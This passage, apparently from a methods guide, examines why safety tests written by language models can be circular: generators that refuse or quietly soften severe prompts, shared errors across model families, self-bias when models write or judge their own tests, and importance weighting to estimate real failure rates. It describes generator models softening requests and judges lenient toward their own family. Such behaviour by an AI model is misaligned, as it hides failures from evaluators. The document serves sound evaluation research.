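A chat model that writes test prompts has had its own safety training, so it may decline to write a harmful request or write a milder one. Suppose the evaluator asks for 800 mild prompts, on which the target fails 2% of the time, and 200 severe ones, on which it fails 20% of the time. The full suite would produce 16 + 40 = 56 failures, a rate of 5.6%. The table shows what happens if the generator does not write 150 of the severe prompts as requested.

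| What the generator does with the 150 | Prompts in the suite | Failures | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes them as requested | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Refuses | 850 | 26 | 3.1% |
| Writes mild versions | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

A refusal leaves a visible gap in the grid, but a softened prompt fills its cell, so the evaluator will notice the softening only if someone reads the prompts without seeing the requests.

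The example assumes that the target fails more often on severe requests. It may fail less often on blunt requests, since a target with similar safety training may refuse them as reliably as the generator refuses to write them. Leaving out those prompts would then make the pass rate too low, if anything.

Disguised requests are a bigger worry. To produce one, the evaluator has to tell the generator what the user is hiding, for instance that a teenager who pretends to have a cold wants to get high on cough syrup. Given that intention, the generator may refuse, or have the teenager hint at it. The target would receive only an innocent-sounding question about doses, and it might well answer. The generator's refusals would then remove the prompts on which the target fails.

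Published papers describe attempts to prevent softening but give little evidence of how common it is. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini to write requests that a model should refuse, with instructions to leave out disclaimers, moral framing and any mention of safety rules. Models also don't always refuse to write harmful prompts. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 of them, each paired with a harmless one, when instructed to act as a safety researcher building a benchmark. The harmful prompts were direct commands of 12 to 14 words, which leaves little room for a cover story.

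With white-box access, the evaluator can instead use a base model, which has had little or no training to refuse, or fine-tune an open chat model on harmful prompts from existing test sets. Steering is less promising because it did poorly on toxicity. Whichever method she uses, she should report how many requests the generator declined in each cell.

### Four relationships between generator and target

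How much each kind of overlap matters depends on how the two models are related. The table gives rough expectations, not measurements, based on how the models are trained.

| Generator | Shared knowledge gaps | Shared style | Resemblance to the target's safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Complete | Complete | High if it writes freely |
| The target's base model | Large | Small | Small |
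| A model trained on the target's outputs, or the reverse | Partial | Large | High if those outputs included safety data |
| A model from another laboratory | Partial, and larger between strong models | Moderate | Depends on both developers' methods |

When an open model serves as both generator and target, the easiest way to get prompts is to start a user turn and let the model complete it. *Magpie* speculated that models recall such prompts from their training data, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) largely confirmed this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The researchers used embeddings to compare generated texts with the 939,000 examples from the first stage of the model's assistant training. One generated multiple-choice arithmetic problem differed from a training example in little more than its incorrect options. Character-by-character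 string matching gave the pair a similarity of 0.70, while embeddings gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine in ten such matches.

In a smaller comparison, texts that began with the user marker had an average similarity of 0.892 to their nearest training example, compared with 0.857 for texts without it, so much of the similarity does not depend on the marker. A separate model, trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

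A suite made this way partly measures how the target answers questions it was trained on. Barbero and colleagues studied general training data and mathematics questions, so the effect on safety prompts is unknown. Even so, an evaluator whose target is an open model should not let it write its own suite freely. If the developer has published the training data, she can compare the suite with it, and she should use embeddings to do so.

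The target's own base model has most of the target's knowledge and most of its gaps, without the chat style or the habit of refusing. It has seen at most some of the later safety-training data, which Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly include in earlier training. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models fall back on base training in unfamiliar situations, the base model might help to find failures by showing how the target is likely to behave there. Its prompts would still tend to leave out what neither model has learned.

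Developers often use distillation, which trains a student model on text or probabilities from a teacher model. The clearest evidence that students inherit mistakes comes from particle physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares 30 pairs of teacher and student classifiers. In every pair, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than an identical model trained without a teacher.

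Whether a student language model inherits its teacher's errors depends on the training method. For *ErrOPD* (2026), researchers trained two teachers to cut a list short, which they did in 48% and 78% of samples. Students trained with forward KL, an objective that penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher writes, made the same error in 25% and 63% of samples by the end of training. Students trained with reverse KL, which penalises a student for writing what the teacher seldom would, did not inherit the error. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep* similarly reports that students' safety depended on the teacher.

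Traits can also pass through data unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. A student model trained only on number sequences from a teacher with a strong preference for cats may pick up the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on the settings of light fine-tuning and disappeared when training changed all the weights. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to cause circularity between fully trained models.

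Evaluators may be in this situation without realising it. The Think version of Olmo 3, for example, would not be an independent check on either of the two models that wrote its training examples. Evaluators often cannot find out which models' outputs a commercial model was trained on.

Switching to another company's model reduces the overlap less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models. It suggests overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes. But these correlations overstate shared faults, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, the errors of two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation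 of 1.

A comparison of models as judges avoids that problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known solutions. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. The formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

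effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × mean correlation)

so the three count as 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of nine judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.60, though their accuracy was only 71%. Some of those shared errors may be cases where the models were right and the label was wrong.

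Hossain and colleagues also found a mean correlation of 0.42 among strong commercial models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, all from Google. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair hardly changed the result. Reinforcement learning on preferences did not explain the correlations either, because it slightly lowered the correlation among three small open models.

Pairs of one strong commercial model and one small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07, which favors using a small open-weight generator to test a commercial model. However, the small models were right only about two times in three, so many of their errors were mistakes that a strong model no longer makes. A generator whose faults differ from the target's may therefore still fail to find the target's faults.

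A direct check for a family advantage needs at least two generators and two targets from different families. *Sci2Pol* (2025) reports such a check on a test of turning scientific papers into policy briefs. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each generated a version of the test data, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each took both versions. On one task, both targets scored 10 to 12 points lower on DeepSeek-R1's data than on o3's. If GPT-4o had benefited from sharing a family with o3, its score should have dropped much more than DeepSeek-V3's, but the two drops differed by at most 2 points. Policy briefs give a generator nothing to refuse and have little in common with safety-training prompts, so the result is better evidence about shared knowledge and style than about the other ways a safety test can become circular.

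## How large the bias from self-written tests is and what reduces it

Two research groups have measured self-bias, the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote or scored itself. One studied machine translation and the other studied questions on mathematics, language and common sense, so their numbers don't carry over directly to safety prompts. But both groups separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of scoring it, and both tried ways to reduce the bias.

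### Ranks from oneself and from one's peers

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, are mostly a Google team, not the Xu and colleagues who built TroubleLLM. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write 200 texts each in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the author of each text scored the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined:

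self-bias of a model = its rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

bias(i) = θ(i, i) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ θ(i, j), summed over every j other than i

Here θ(i, j) is the average rank of model i on the test written by model j, and n is the number of models. A negative value means the model ranks better on its own test than on the tests written by the other models. The table gives average ranks over the four languages. They lie below 2 because models with equal scores share the better rank.

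| Translator | On Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude's rank is 1.123 on its own test, and 1.564 and 1.782 on its peers' tests, an average of 1.673. Its self-bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550, or about half a place out of three. Each model comes first on its own test, so anyone using one of these tests to choose a translator would choose the model that wrote it.

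To separate the models' roles as test writer and scorer, Xu and colleagues also had an independent translation metric score the model-written tests, and had the models score translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Scores the answers only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
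| Writes and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

They conclude that the biases from writing and scoring compound. All three models did show more bias when they both wrote and scored than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more bias when they only scored, so only Claude's figures fit that conclusion. The comparison is loose because the human-written texts were different texts. For every model, though, scoring alone produced more bias than writing alone.

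With so few models, part of a model's measured self-bias may come from bias in its peers' tests. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, so a fair test gives each an average rank of 2. If B's test always puts B first and the other two tests are fair, A averages 2.5 on B's test and 2 on C's. The formula then gives A a self-bias of 2 − (2.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = −0.25, although A's own test is fair. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference, not distance from the truth.

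### Why instructions to vary the texts did not help

The bias appeared even though the instruction for each text named a random topic, subtopic, style and length, much as an attribute grid does. Even across topics, each model's Bemba and Aymara texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. All three models also used a less varied vocabulary than human writers.

About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained heavy repetition. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's own translation left the repeats out. Xu and colleagues suggest that models handle their own garbled text better than other models do, but the evidence is thin. Their percentages imply that Gemini kept the repetition when translating 77 of its own 89 garbled texts, while GPT-4.1 kept it in 81 of them and Claude in 84.

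A model can also avoid writing texts that it would translate poorly. When Xu and colleagues asked for a reference translation along with each text, the translations scored better than when they asked for the text alone. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the metric's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Asking a generator for a safety prompt and a reference answer in one step may have the same effect, so it seems wiser to collect the prompts first. But this doesn't remove the bias. When the models wrote only the texts, self-bias on Bemba was still −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

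Self-bias depended heavily on the language of the test. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed between −0.15 and 0.14. The same pattern appeared on a task closer to safety testing. The models wrote open-ended prompts like those people submit to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat models, then answered one another's prompts and scored the answers.

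| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's figure probably overstates its self-bias. Gemini and Claude also ranked better on GPT-4.1's English test than on the other tests, by 0.12 and 0.11, which can happen when a lenient judge awards many ties. About half of GPT-4.1's apparent self-bias may therefore be leniency towards all models.

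These results are reassuring for a medication suite in English, but much less so for a suite in a language the generator writes poorly. But the judges scored accuracy, completeness and clarity, so the experiment doesn't show how they would score safety.

### Filtering for diversity

If repetitive writing causes the bias, dropping the most repetitive texts should reduce it. For each of a model's 200 texts in Bemba and Aymara, Xu and colleagues measured how many short runs of characters it shared with the five most similar texts by the same model. They then compared the 50 texts with the least overlap, the 50 with the most, and 50 chosen at random.

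In the main comparison, the least repetitive texts produced less bias than the most repetitive ones. But an evaluator who doesn't filter the texts gets an ordinary mix, so the random sample is the fairer baseline.

| Role and texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writes only, most varied texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
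| Writes and scores, random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writes and scores, most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Compared with that baseline, filtering made a modest difference when an independent metric scored the tests. When the models also scored the tests, filtering helped Gemini and made almost no difference for the other two. The method requires about four times as many texts as the final test will contain, which takes little compute for short helpline questions. But it compares only wording, not meaning, and it can't add a topic that the generator never wrote about.

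### Comparing with a human-written test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, use human-written tests as the standard instead of the opinion of peers. Because one test can be harder than another, they first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative performance = score of the model ÷ average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

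In symbols, with R(M, T) for the score of model M on test T and R̄(T) for the average of the reference models:

B(M) = R(M, own) / R̄(own) − R(M, human) / R̄(human)

Suppose a model scores 72% on its own test and 66% on the human-written test, and the reference models average 60% on both. Its relative performance is 1.2 on its own test and 1.1 on the human-written one, so its self-bias is 0.1. Here a positive value means an inflated score, whereas in the translation study a negative value does.

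Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote questions and answer keys for two existing human-written tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The human-written tests are an imperfect standard because they are public. A statistical check found signs that two of the seven models had been trained on MATH questions and four on MMLU-Pro questions. A model trained on the human-written test scores unusually high on it, which makes its self-bias look too small. Its high score also raises the level against which the models not trained on the test are compared. An evaluator who compares generated safety prompts with an old public set has the same problem.

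### Wrong labels, topic and style

Yuan and colleagues then traced the bias to three causes by changing one part of the test at a time. To measure the effect of style, they had the model reword human-written questions and kept the human answer key. For wrong labels, they kept the human questions and had the model write the answer key. For topic, they had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for a person, reword and answer the model's own questions.

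| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Topic | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Style | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Self-bias as a whole | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Wrong labels account for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three causes. That sum is larger than the total measured bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so the causes overlap and the percentages are approximate. The topic figure also depends on how well o3-mini substitutes for a human annotator.

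The effect of wrong labels is easy to explain. A model that believes something false writes the false answer into the key and later gives the same answer in the test, which counts as correct. Yuan and colleagues prove that marking one's own test can't lower the expected score on average. Take T models, and let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y. The average gain from using one's own key, instead of the key of a model drawn at random from the group, is

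gain = (1/(2T²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

The average gain from grading models on their own answer keys can't be negative, because it is a sum of squares. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, and one says yes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. The first agrees with its own key 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time and the second 52%, an average of 67%. If the key comes from either model at random, their average agreement is 62.5%, so the gain is 4.5 percentage points.

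If both models say yes with probability 0.9, the gain is zero, even if the right answer is no. Self-bias therefore measures how much a model's errors differ from those of other models and leaves out the errors they all share. The translation formula has the same limit because a fault that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranks. Gill and colleagues' reading tests probably have such a fault, since models from every developer scored higher on the questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. A suite can therefore be far too easy even when it has no measurable self-bias.

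### What the remedies achieved

SILENCER has four remedies. The first three change individual questions, and the last combines whole tests.

1. *Merged attributes.* Each generator lists topics and other attributes for the test. Every generator then sees all the lists and merges the good entries into its own, so its questions cover more than its own favourite subjects.
2. *Cross-paraphrasing.* A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning, so no test has a single style.
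3. *Label correction.* All the generators answer each question. The author of the question reads their answers and reasoning, then decides whether to change its label.
4. *Weighted ensemble.* The final test draws questions from every generator, with more from those whose results agree with the results of the combined test.

A loop computes the weights, starting with equal ones. Each round scores every model on the combined test, correlates these scores with the scores on each generator's separate test, sets negative correlations to almost zero, and rescales the values to add up to 1. The loop repeats until the weights stop changing. If the correlations settled at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the weights would be 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and a suite of 1,000 questions would contain 450, 400 and 150 from the three generators.

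The table shows how much self-bias remained as Yuan and colleagues added the remedies. The starting values differ slightly from the earlier ones because these are averages over many random choices of generators and reference models.

| Remedies in use | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| Merged attributes only | 0.1179 | 0.0748 | 0.1059 |
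| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.1074 | 0.0759 | 0.1107 |
| Label correction only | 0.1109 | 0.0583 | 0.1021 |
| All three of these | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| All three, with tests pooled equally | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

The first three remedies together removed only 15% to 36% of the bias, and plain pooling removed most of the rest. Much of pooling's effect is dilution, because each model writes only a third of the questions when three generators contribute equally, and only a seventh when seven do. Dividing the 0.100 bias in mathematics by three and seven gives 0.033 and 0.014. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 and 0.008 with plain pooling.

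Weighting needs a fair number of generators to be useful. With three, it barely changed the bias (0.030 against 0.031), because the loop could not identify which generator was biased. With seven, it lowered the bias from 0.008 to 0.005.

A better check on the finished tests is whether the reference models score similarly on them and on the human-written ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.655 to 0.833 on average over the three tasks and two ways of generating questions. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens. Label correction raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%, according to o3-mini, so about one label in ten was still wrong.

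### The judge in place of the answer key

A question about a missed dose usually has no answer key, so the judge's verdict serves as the label. A judge that shares the target's false beliefs distorts the results as much as a wrong label would. Both studies found more bias from judging the answers than from writing the questions, so the choice of judge probably matters more than the choice of generator.

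A judge that gives its own answers high marks may simply have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts reference judgements from the judge's scores and counts only the difference as bias. It also names the style of the answers and the data in the judge's later training as influences on the size of the bias. For the medication suite, the pharmacist could mark 100 of the target's answers. If he passes 90 and the judge passes 95, the judge is too lenient by five percentage points, whatever the reason.

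Direct evidence on safety answers is limited. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. This pattern is what one would expect if judges favored models from their own family, but the check covered only 150 responses, so the gap amounts to at most 12 answers.

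*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines self-evaluation bias as a judge model being less likely to call an answer unsafe when the answer comes from its own model family. In its tests, four models judging their own answers missed unsafe ones at a rate at least 11.4% higher than a system in which all four debate the verdict. A debate among four models might beat any single judge, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of models judging their own answers.

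Their accuracy figures allow a fairer comparison, because they cover each model and the other three judging the same answers individually. GPT-5 judged 76.0% of its own answers correctly, while the other three averaged 82.8% on them. Grok-3 also did worse than the others on its own answers (84.5% against 88.5%), but Llama 3.1 8B (96.5% against 95.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (86.5% against 84.8%) did slightly better. These figures can't settle the matter, because accuracy counts wrongly flagged answers as well as missed ones, but they don't show a general self-evaluation bias.

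Even so, using an outside judge takes little extra effort. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it a conflict of interest when a model scores safety-filtered versions of itself or of a close relative. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots built on Petri, uses an auditor and a judge from different companies and calibrates the judge against a stricter rubric. A second judge that checks the first also works better when it comes from a different model family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B judged factual answers while a misleading cue, such as an appeal to authority, pushed it towards the wrong verdict. A check by another Qwen model raised its accuracy under appeals to authority from 66.5% to 74.0%. A check by GPT-4o did better than the Qwen check on three of the four kinds of cue.

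### Self-bias on safety prompts

No published study seems to have measured self-bias in prompts written to test safety. The closest study is *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), in which language models referee a tabletop role-playing game, and GPT, Claude and Gemini models write attacks meant to make the referee rule wrongly.

Raw failure rates are a misleading measure of self-bias because Gemini wrote the strongest attacks against every model family and GPT the weakest. GPT models fell for 3.5% of attacks by GPT models and 19.3% of the others, while Gemini models fell for 14.9% of attacks from their own family and 3.5% of the others. After adjusting for the strength of each generator and the general robustness of each family, the ratio of actual to expected failures on a family's own attacks was 1.11 for GPT, 0.88 for Claude and 1.11 for Gemini,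 where 1 means no family effect.

An evaluator could run the same kind of check with two generators and two targets from the same two families, A and B, and a judge from neither. Suppose the failure rates on the medication suite are these:

| Prompts written by | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 4% | 6% |
| Generator B | 10% | 15% |

Target A fails far less on prompts from its own family, but target B also fails far less on those prompts, because generator A writes easier ones. Dividing the product of the two same-family failure rates by the product of the two cross-family rates gives (4 × 15) / (6 × 10) = 1, so there is no family effect. If target A failed on only 2% of its own family's prompts, the ratio would be 0.5. With 1,000 prompts from each generator, chance alone could put the ratio between about 0.6 and 1.6, so detecting a small family effect would take several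 thousand prompts.

The evaluator should calculate self-bias from failure rates instead of pass rates. Suppose the reference models pass 97% of both tests, while a target passes 99% of its own prompts and 98% of the human-written ones. SILENCER's formula gives a self-bias of only 0.010, although the target fails half as often on its own prompts as on the human-written ones.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) bases its safety prompts on documented incidents from a public database and tries to keep the roles in testing apart by using three separate groups of models. One group gives feedback on difficulty while the generator writes, another helps to select the final prompts, and the last takes the test. Replacing the small open models in the feedback group with commercial ones left the final ranking nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.928), and so did changing the judge (about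 0.86). The same generator wrote the prompts throughout, so these results don't show how much the ranking depends on the generator. The ranking could also be stable even if the measured failure rates were all too low.

Gemma, Llama and Qwen models helped select the prompts in SSP-Bench, which then tested newer models from the same three families. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) suggests that this overlap matters, because refusal behaviour on prompts about demographic groups varied less across generations within the Llama and Qwen families than between the two families. However, the paper covers few generations, and the differences were not statistically significant.

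### Remedies when every model shares training data

SILENCER works because its generators make different mistakes. The generators available to an evaluator may have been trained on the same web pages, and some may have been trained on one another's outputs. In that case, some remedies for the bias work better than others.

Merging attributes helps only if at least one generator produces the missing topic. If none does, the topic has to come from the pharmacist or a database of incidents like the one SSP-Bench is based on. Adding topics from these sources also works with a single generator, so it is the safer first step.

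Cross-paraphrasing removes the stylistic traits of one particular model, but chat models share a complete and orderly style, so the paraphrased question still reads as if a chat model wrote it. Xu and colleagues left paraphrasing for later work, partly because the paraphrasing model adds its own habits. A base model or a model fine-tuned on users' messages would be better for paraphrasing, provided that someone checks that the question keeps its meaning.

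Label correction and its equivalent in safety testing, a panel of judges, become less effective as the judges' errors overlap, as they did among the strong commercial models that Hossain and colleagues tested. When judges share a false belief, the panel can even make the results worse, because a judge that was right may change its verdict after reading the others. The only real remedy for shared errors is a source of verdicts other than the models. A pharmacist can't mark every answer but can mark a sample, which should include answers that the judges passed unanimously, since a shared error produces no disagreement to flag it.

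Weighted pooling is the riskiest remedy when generators share training, because it gives more weight to generators whose results agree. Suppose a test suite pools five generators, four of them trained on the outputs of one teacher model. With equal weights, the independent generator supplies 20% of the prompts. If its prompts expose failures that the other four miss, its results will agree least with the combined test, and the weighting loop will reduce its share. In the worst case, its weight falls almost to zero, and the suite loses the only prompts that could have revealed those failures. Giving each family of generators an equal share, however many models it has, avoids this, and the independent generator would then write half of the suite.

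Even when the models are not fully independent, pooling prompts from several generators dilutes the patterns of any single one, and using a judge other than the target removes the bias from a model grading its own answers. But an evaluator with only one model family available might do better to spend the money for a second and third generator on 200 prompts written by people, which she can also use to check the generated ones.

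## From a failure rate on generated prompts to a failure rate in use

Even a medication suite without any self-bias would measure how the target answers the generator's questions, which differ from the ones callers ask. This matters little if the evaluator is looking for failures for the developer to fix, because a dangerous answer about St John's wort is worth knowing about even if the suite's mix of questions is odd. It matters more if she wants to tell the pharmacy how many callers in a thousand will get unsafe advice, since that number depends largely on the mix.

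Search methods such as Rainbow Teaming are built to find failures, so their success rates are almost no guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that a harmful answer testers can reproduce proves that the target can give it. A run with no harmful answers is very weak evidence that the target can't give one, since the test would probably have missed a rare failure. Kaur also warns against reading much into an attack's success rate, because an attack that works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike doesn't distinguish between them.

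Anthropic has described a method called abstractive red-teaming, which falls between the two uses. It searches for categories of query, described in ordinary language, in which the target often misbehaves. Fixed sets of handwritten prompts are too small to catch rare failures, while prompt optimisation finds inputs that nobody is likely to type. For the pharmacy, a category might be "questions about herbal remedies from people on prescriptions". The evaluator could then count how many real questions in the helpline's records belong to it, which she can't do with a single optimised prompt.

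### Weighting prompts by how often users write them

Suppose 20% of the generator's questions are plain ("forgot bp tablet, take 2 tonight?") and 80% are elaborate, with full sentences and a medical history. Among real callers, 90% of questions are plain and 10% are elaborate. The target fails on 1% of plain questions and 5% of elaborate ones.

failure rate on the suite = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

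failure rate in use = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

The suite overstates the problem threefold, even though the target's answers and the judge's verdicts are all correct. Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each prompt by how often users write it relative to how often the generator does. Let g(x) be the probability that the generator writes prompt x, let u(x) be the probability that a user writes it, and let f(x) be 1 if the target fails on x and 0 otherwise.

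w(x) = u(x) / g(x)

estimated failure rate in use = Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) ÷ Σ w(xᵢ)

A plain question gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 and an elaborate one 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. In a suite of 100, the 20 plain questions have a total weight of 90 and the 80 elaborate ones a total weight of 10. The expected result is (90 × 1% + 10 × 5%) ÷ 100, or 1.4%.

The price is precision, because a fifth of the prompts now carry nine tenths of the weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

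effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w² = 100² ÷ (20 × 4.5² + 80 × 0.125²) ≈ 25

By a rule of thumb that considers only the weights, 100 generated prompts carry about as much information as 25 real ones. With the failure rates in this example, an exact calculation gives about 34. Even a suite of 1,000 generated prompts would leave a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, so an estimate of 1.4% would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.7%.

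A smaller effective sample size also weakens the evidence from a run with no failures. Kaur calculates that if a target fails on 1% of prompts, it takes 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failure below 5%. If the effective sample size is a quarter of the number of generated prompts, the evaluator would need about 1,200 of them. Rarer failures soon require an impractical number of prompts. For example, a run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77.

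The evaluator should therefore fix the mix before generating, where she can. If she asks for nine plain questions to every elaborate one and the generator complies, every weight is 1 and she loses no precision from weighting.

### Where the two probabilities come from

White-box access supplies g(x). The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens, using the probabilities the generator actually sampled from. A higher temperature, guidance or a steering vector changes those probabilities, so she has to compute them with the same settings. A grid adds a complication, because a question written for the nursing student might also have come from the instruction for the worried parent. If s(c) is the share of the suite requested from cell c, then

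g(x) = Σ_c s(c) × p(x | instruction for cell c)

With 200 cells and 1,000 prompts, this takes 200,000 short scoring runs. She can manage that on her own machine, but she can't do it through an interface that returns probabilities only for text the model has just written.

No model gives u(x) directly, so the evaluator has to build a model of her users, for instance by fine-tuning a base model on their messages, as Naous and colleagues did with WildChat. She could then weight each prompt by its probability under the user model divided by its probability under the generator, but small differences per token multiply over the length of a prompt. If the user model gives each token in a 30-token question a probability 1.3 times as high as the generator does, the question gets a weight of 1.3³⁰, or about 2,600, and can outweigh the rest of the suite.

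Computing weights from features of the prompts, such as topic and length, keeps the weights from becoming extreme. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) does this for programming tests. It fits one model to the features of an old set of prompts and another to those of a new set, then uses the ratio of their probabilities to predict a language model's score on the new set from its score on the old one. In the simplest version, used in the example, the evaluator sorts 200 real questions and all the generated ones into plain and elaborate and compares the shares. She can find both shares by counting, so token probabilities are useful only if she wants a separate weight for each prompt. She should also test the assumption behind coarse groups, that the target fails as often on the generator's plain questions as on the callers' plain questions.

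The most impressive results with importance weighting come from a case where nobody had to model users. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, and defined the true failure rate as the rate over all ways of filling the blanks, each equally likely. Failures turned out to be concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method works in rounds:

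1. Fill the blanks at random and record which problems the model gets wrong.
2. Raise the probability of the values that appeared in the failures, and repeat.
3. Draw a final sample from the adjusted probabilities and weight each failure by its original probability divided by its adjusted one.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. Other gains were much smaller, such as 3.7 times for one model and problem when each answer was a majority vote of four attempts. These results leave out pairs of model and problem with too few failures to measure. An evaluator could apply the method to the medication grid by oversampling the cells where the target fails, if she knows what share of real callers each cell represents.

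Weighting can also help with randomness in the model's answers, since the same prompt may get a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies weighting to a model's answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, and its estimates from 1,000 samples mostly match those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This makes the failure rate for each prompt more precise, but it doesn't measure how often anyone sends that prompt.

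### What breaks the weights

Weighting cannot account for prompts that the generator never writes. Suppose that 5% of callers mix two languages in one question, that the target fails on 20% of these questions, and that the generator never produces one. The true failure rate is then 0.95 × 1.4% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2.3%, but the weighted estimate stays at 1.4%. Kim, Gu and colleagues state formally that the sampling distribution must give some probability to every input that can occur and on which the model can fail. Shared training between generator and target makes it more likely that this condition is violated. Some sampling settings also violate it, such as those that discard unlikely tokens.

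The weights sometimes reveal the gap. When both probabilities are complete, the average weight should be close to 1, but here it would be 0.95 because the generator cannot produce 5% of what users write. This check works only if the user model covers mixed-language questions. Mixing the two sources is a partial remedy. If one prompt in ten comes from the user model, no weight can exceed 10, and any prompt the user model can produce has a chance of entering the suite. Kim, Gu and colleagues use such a mixture for the same reason.

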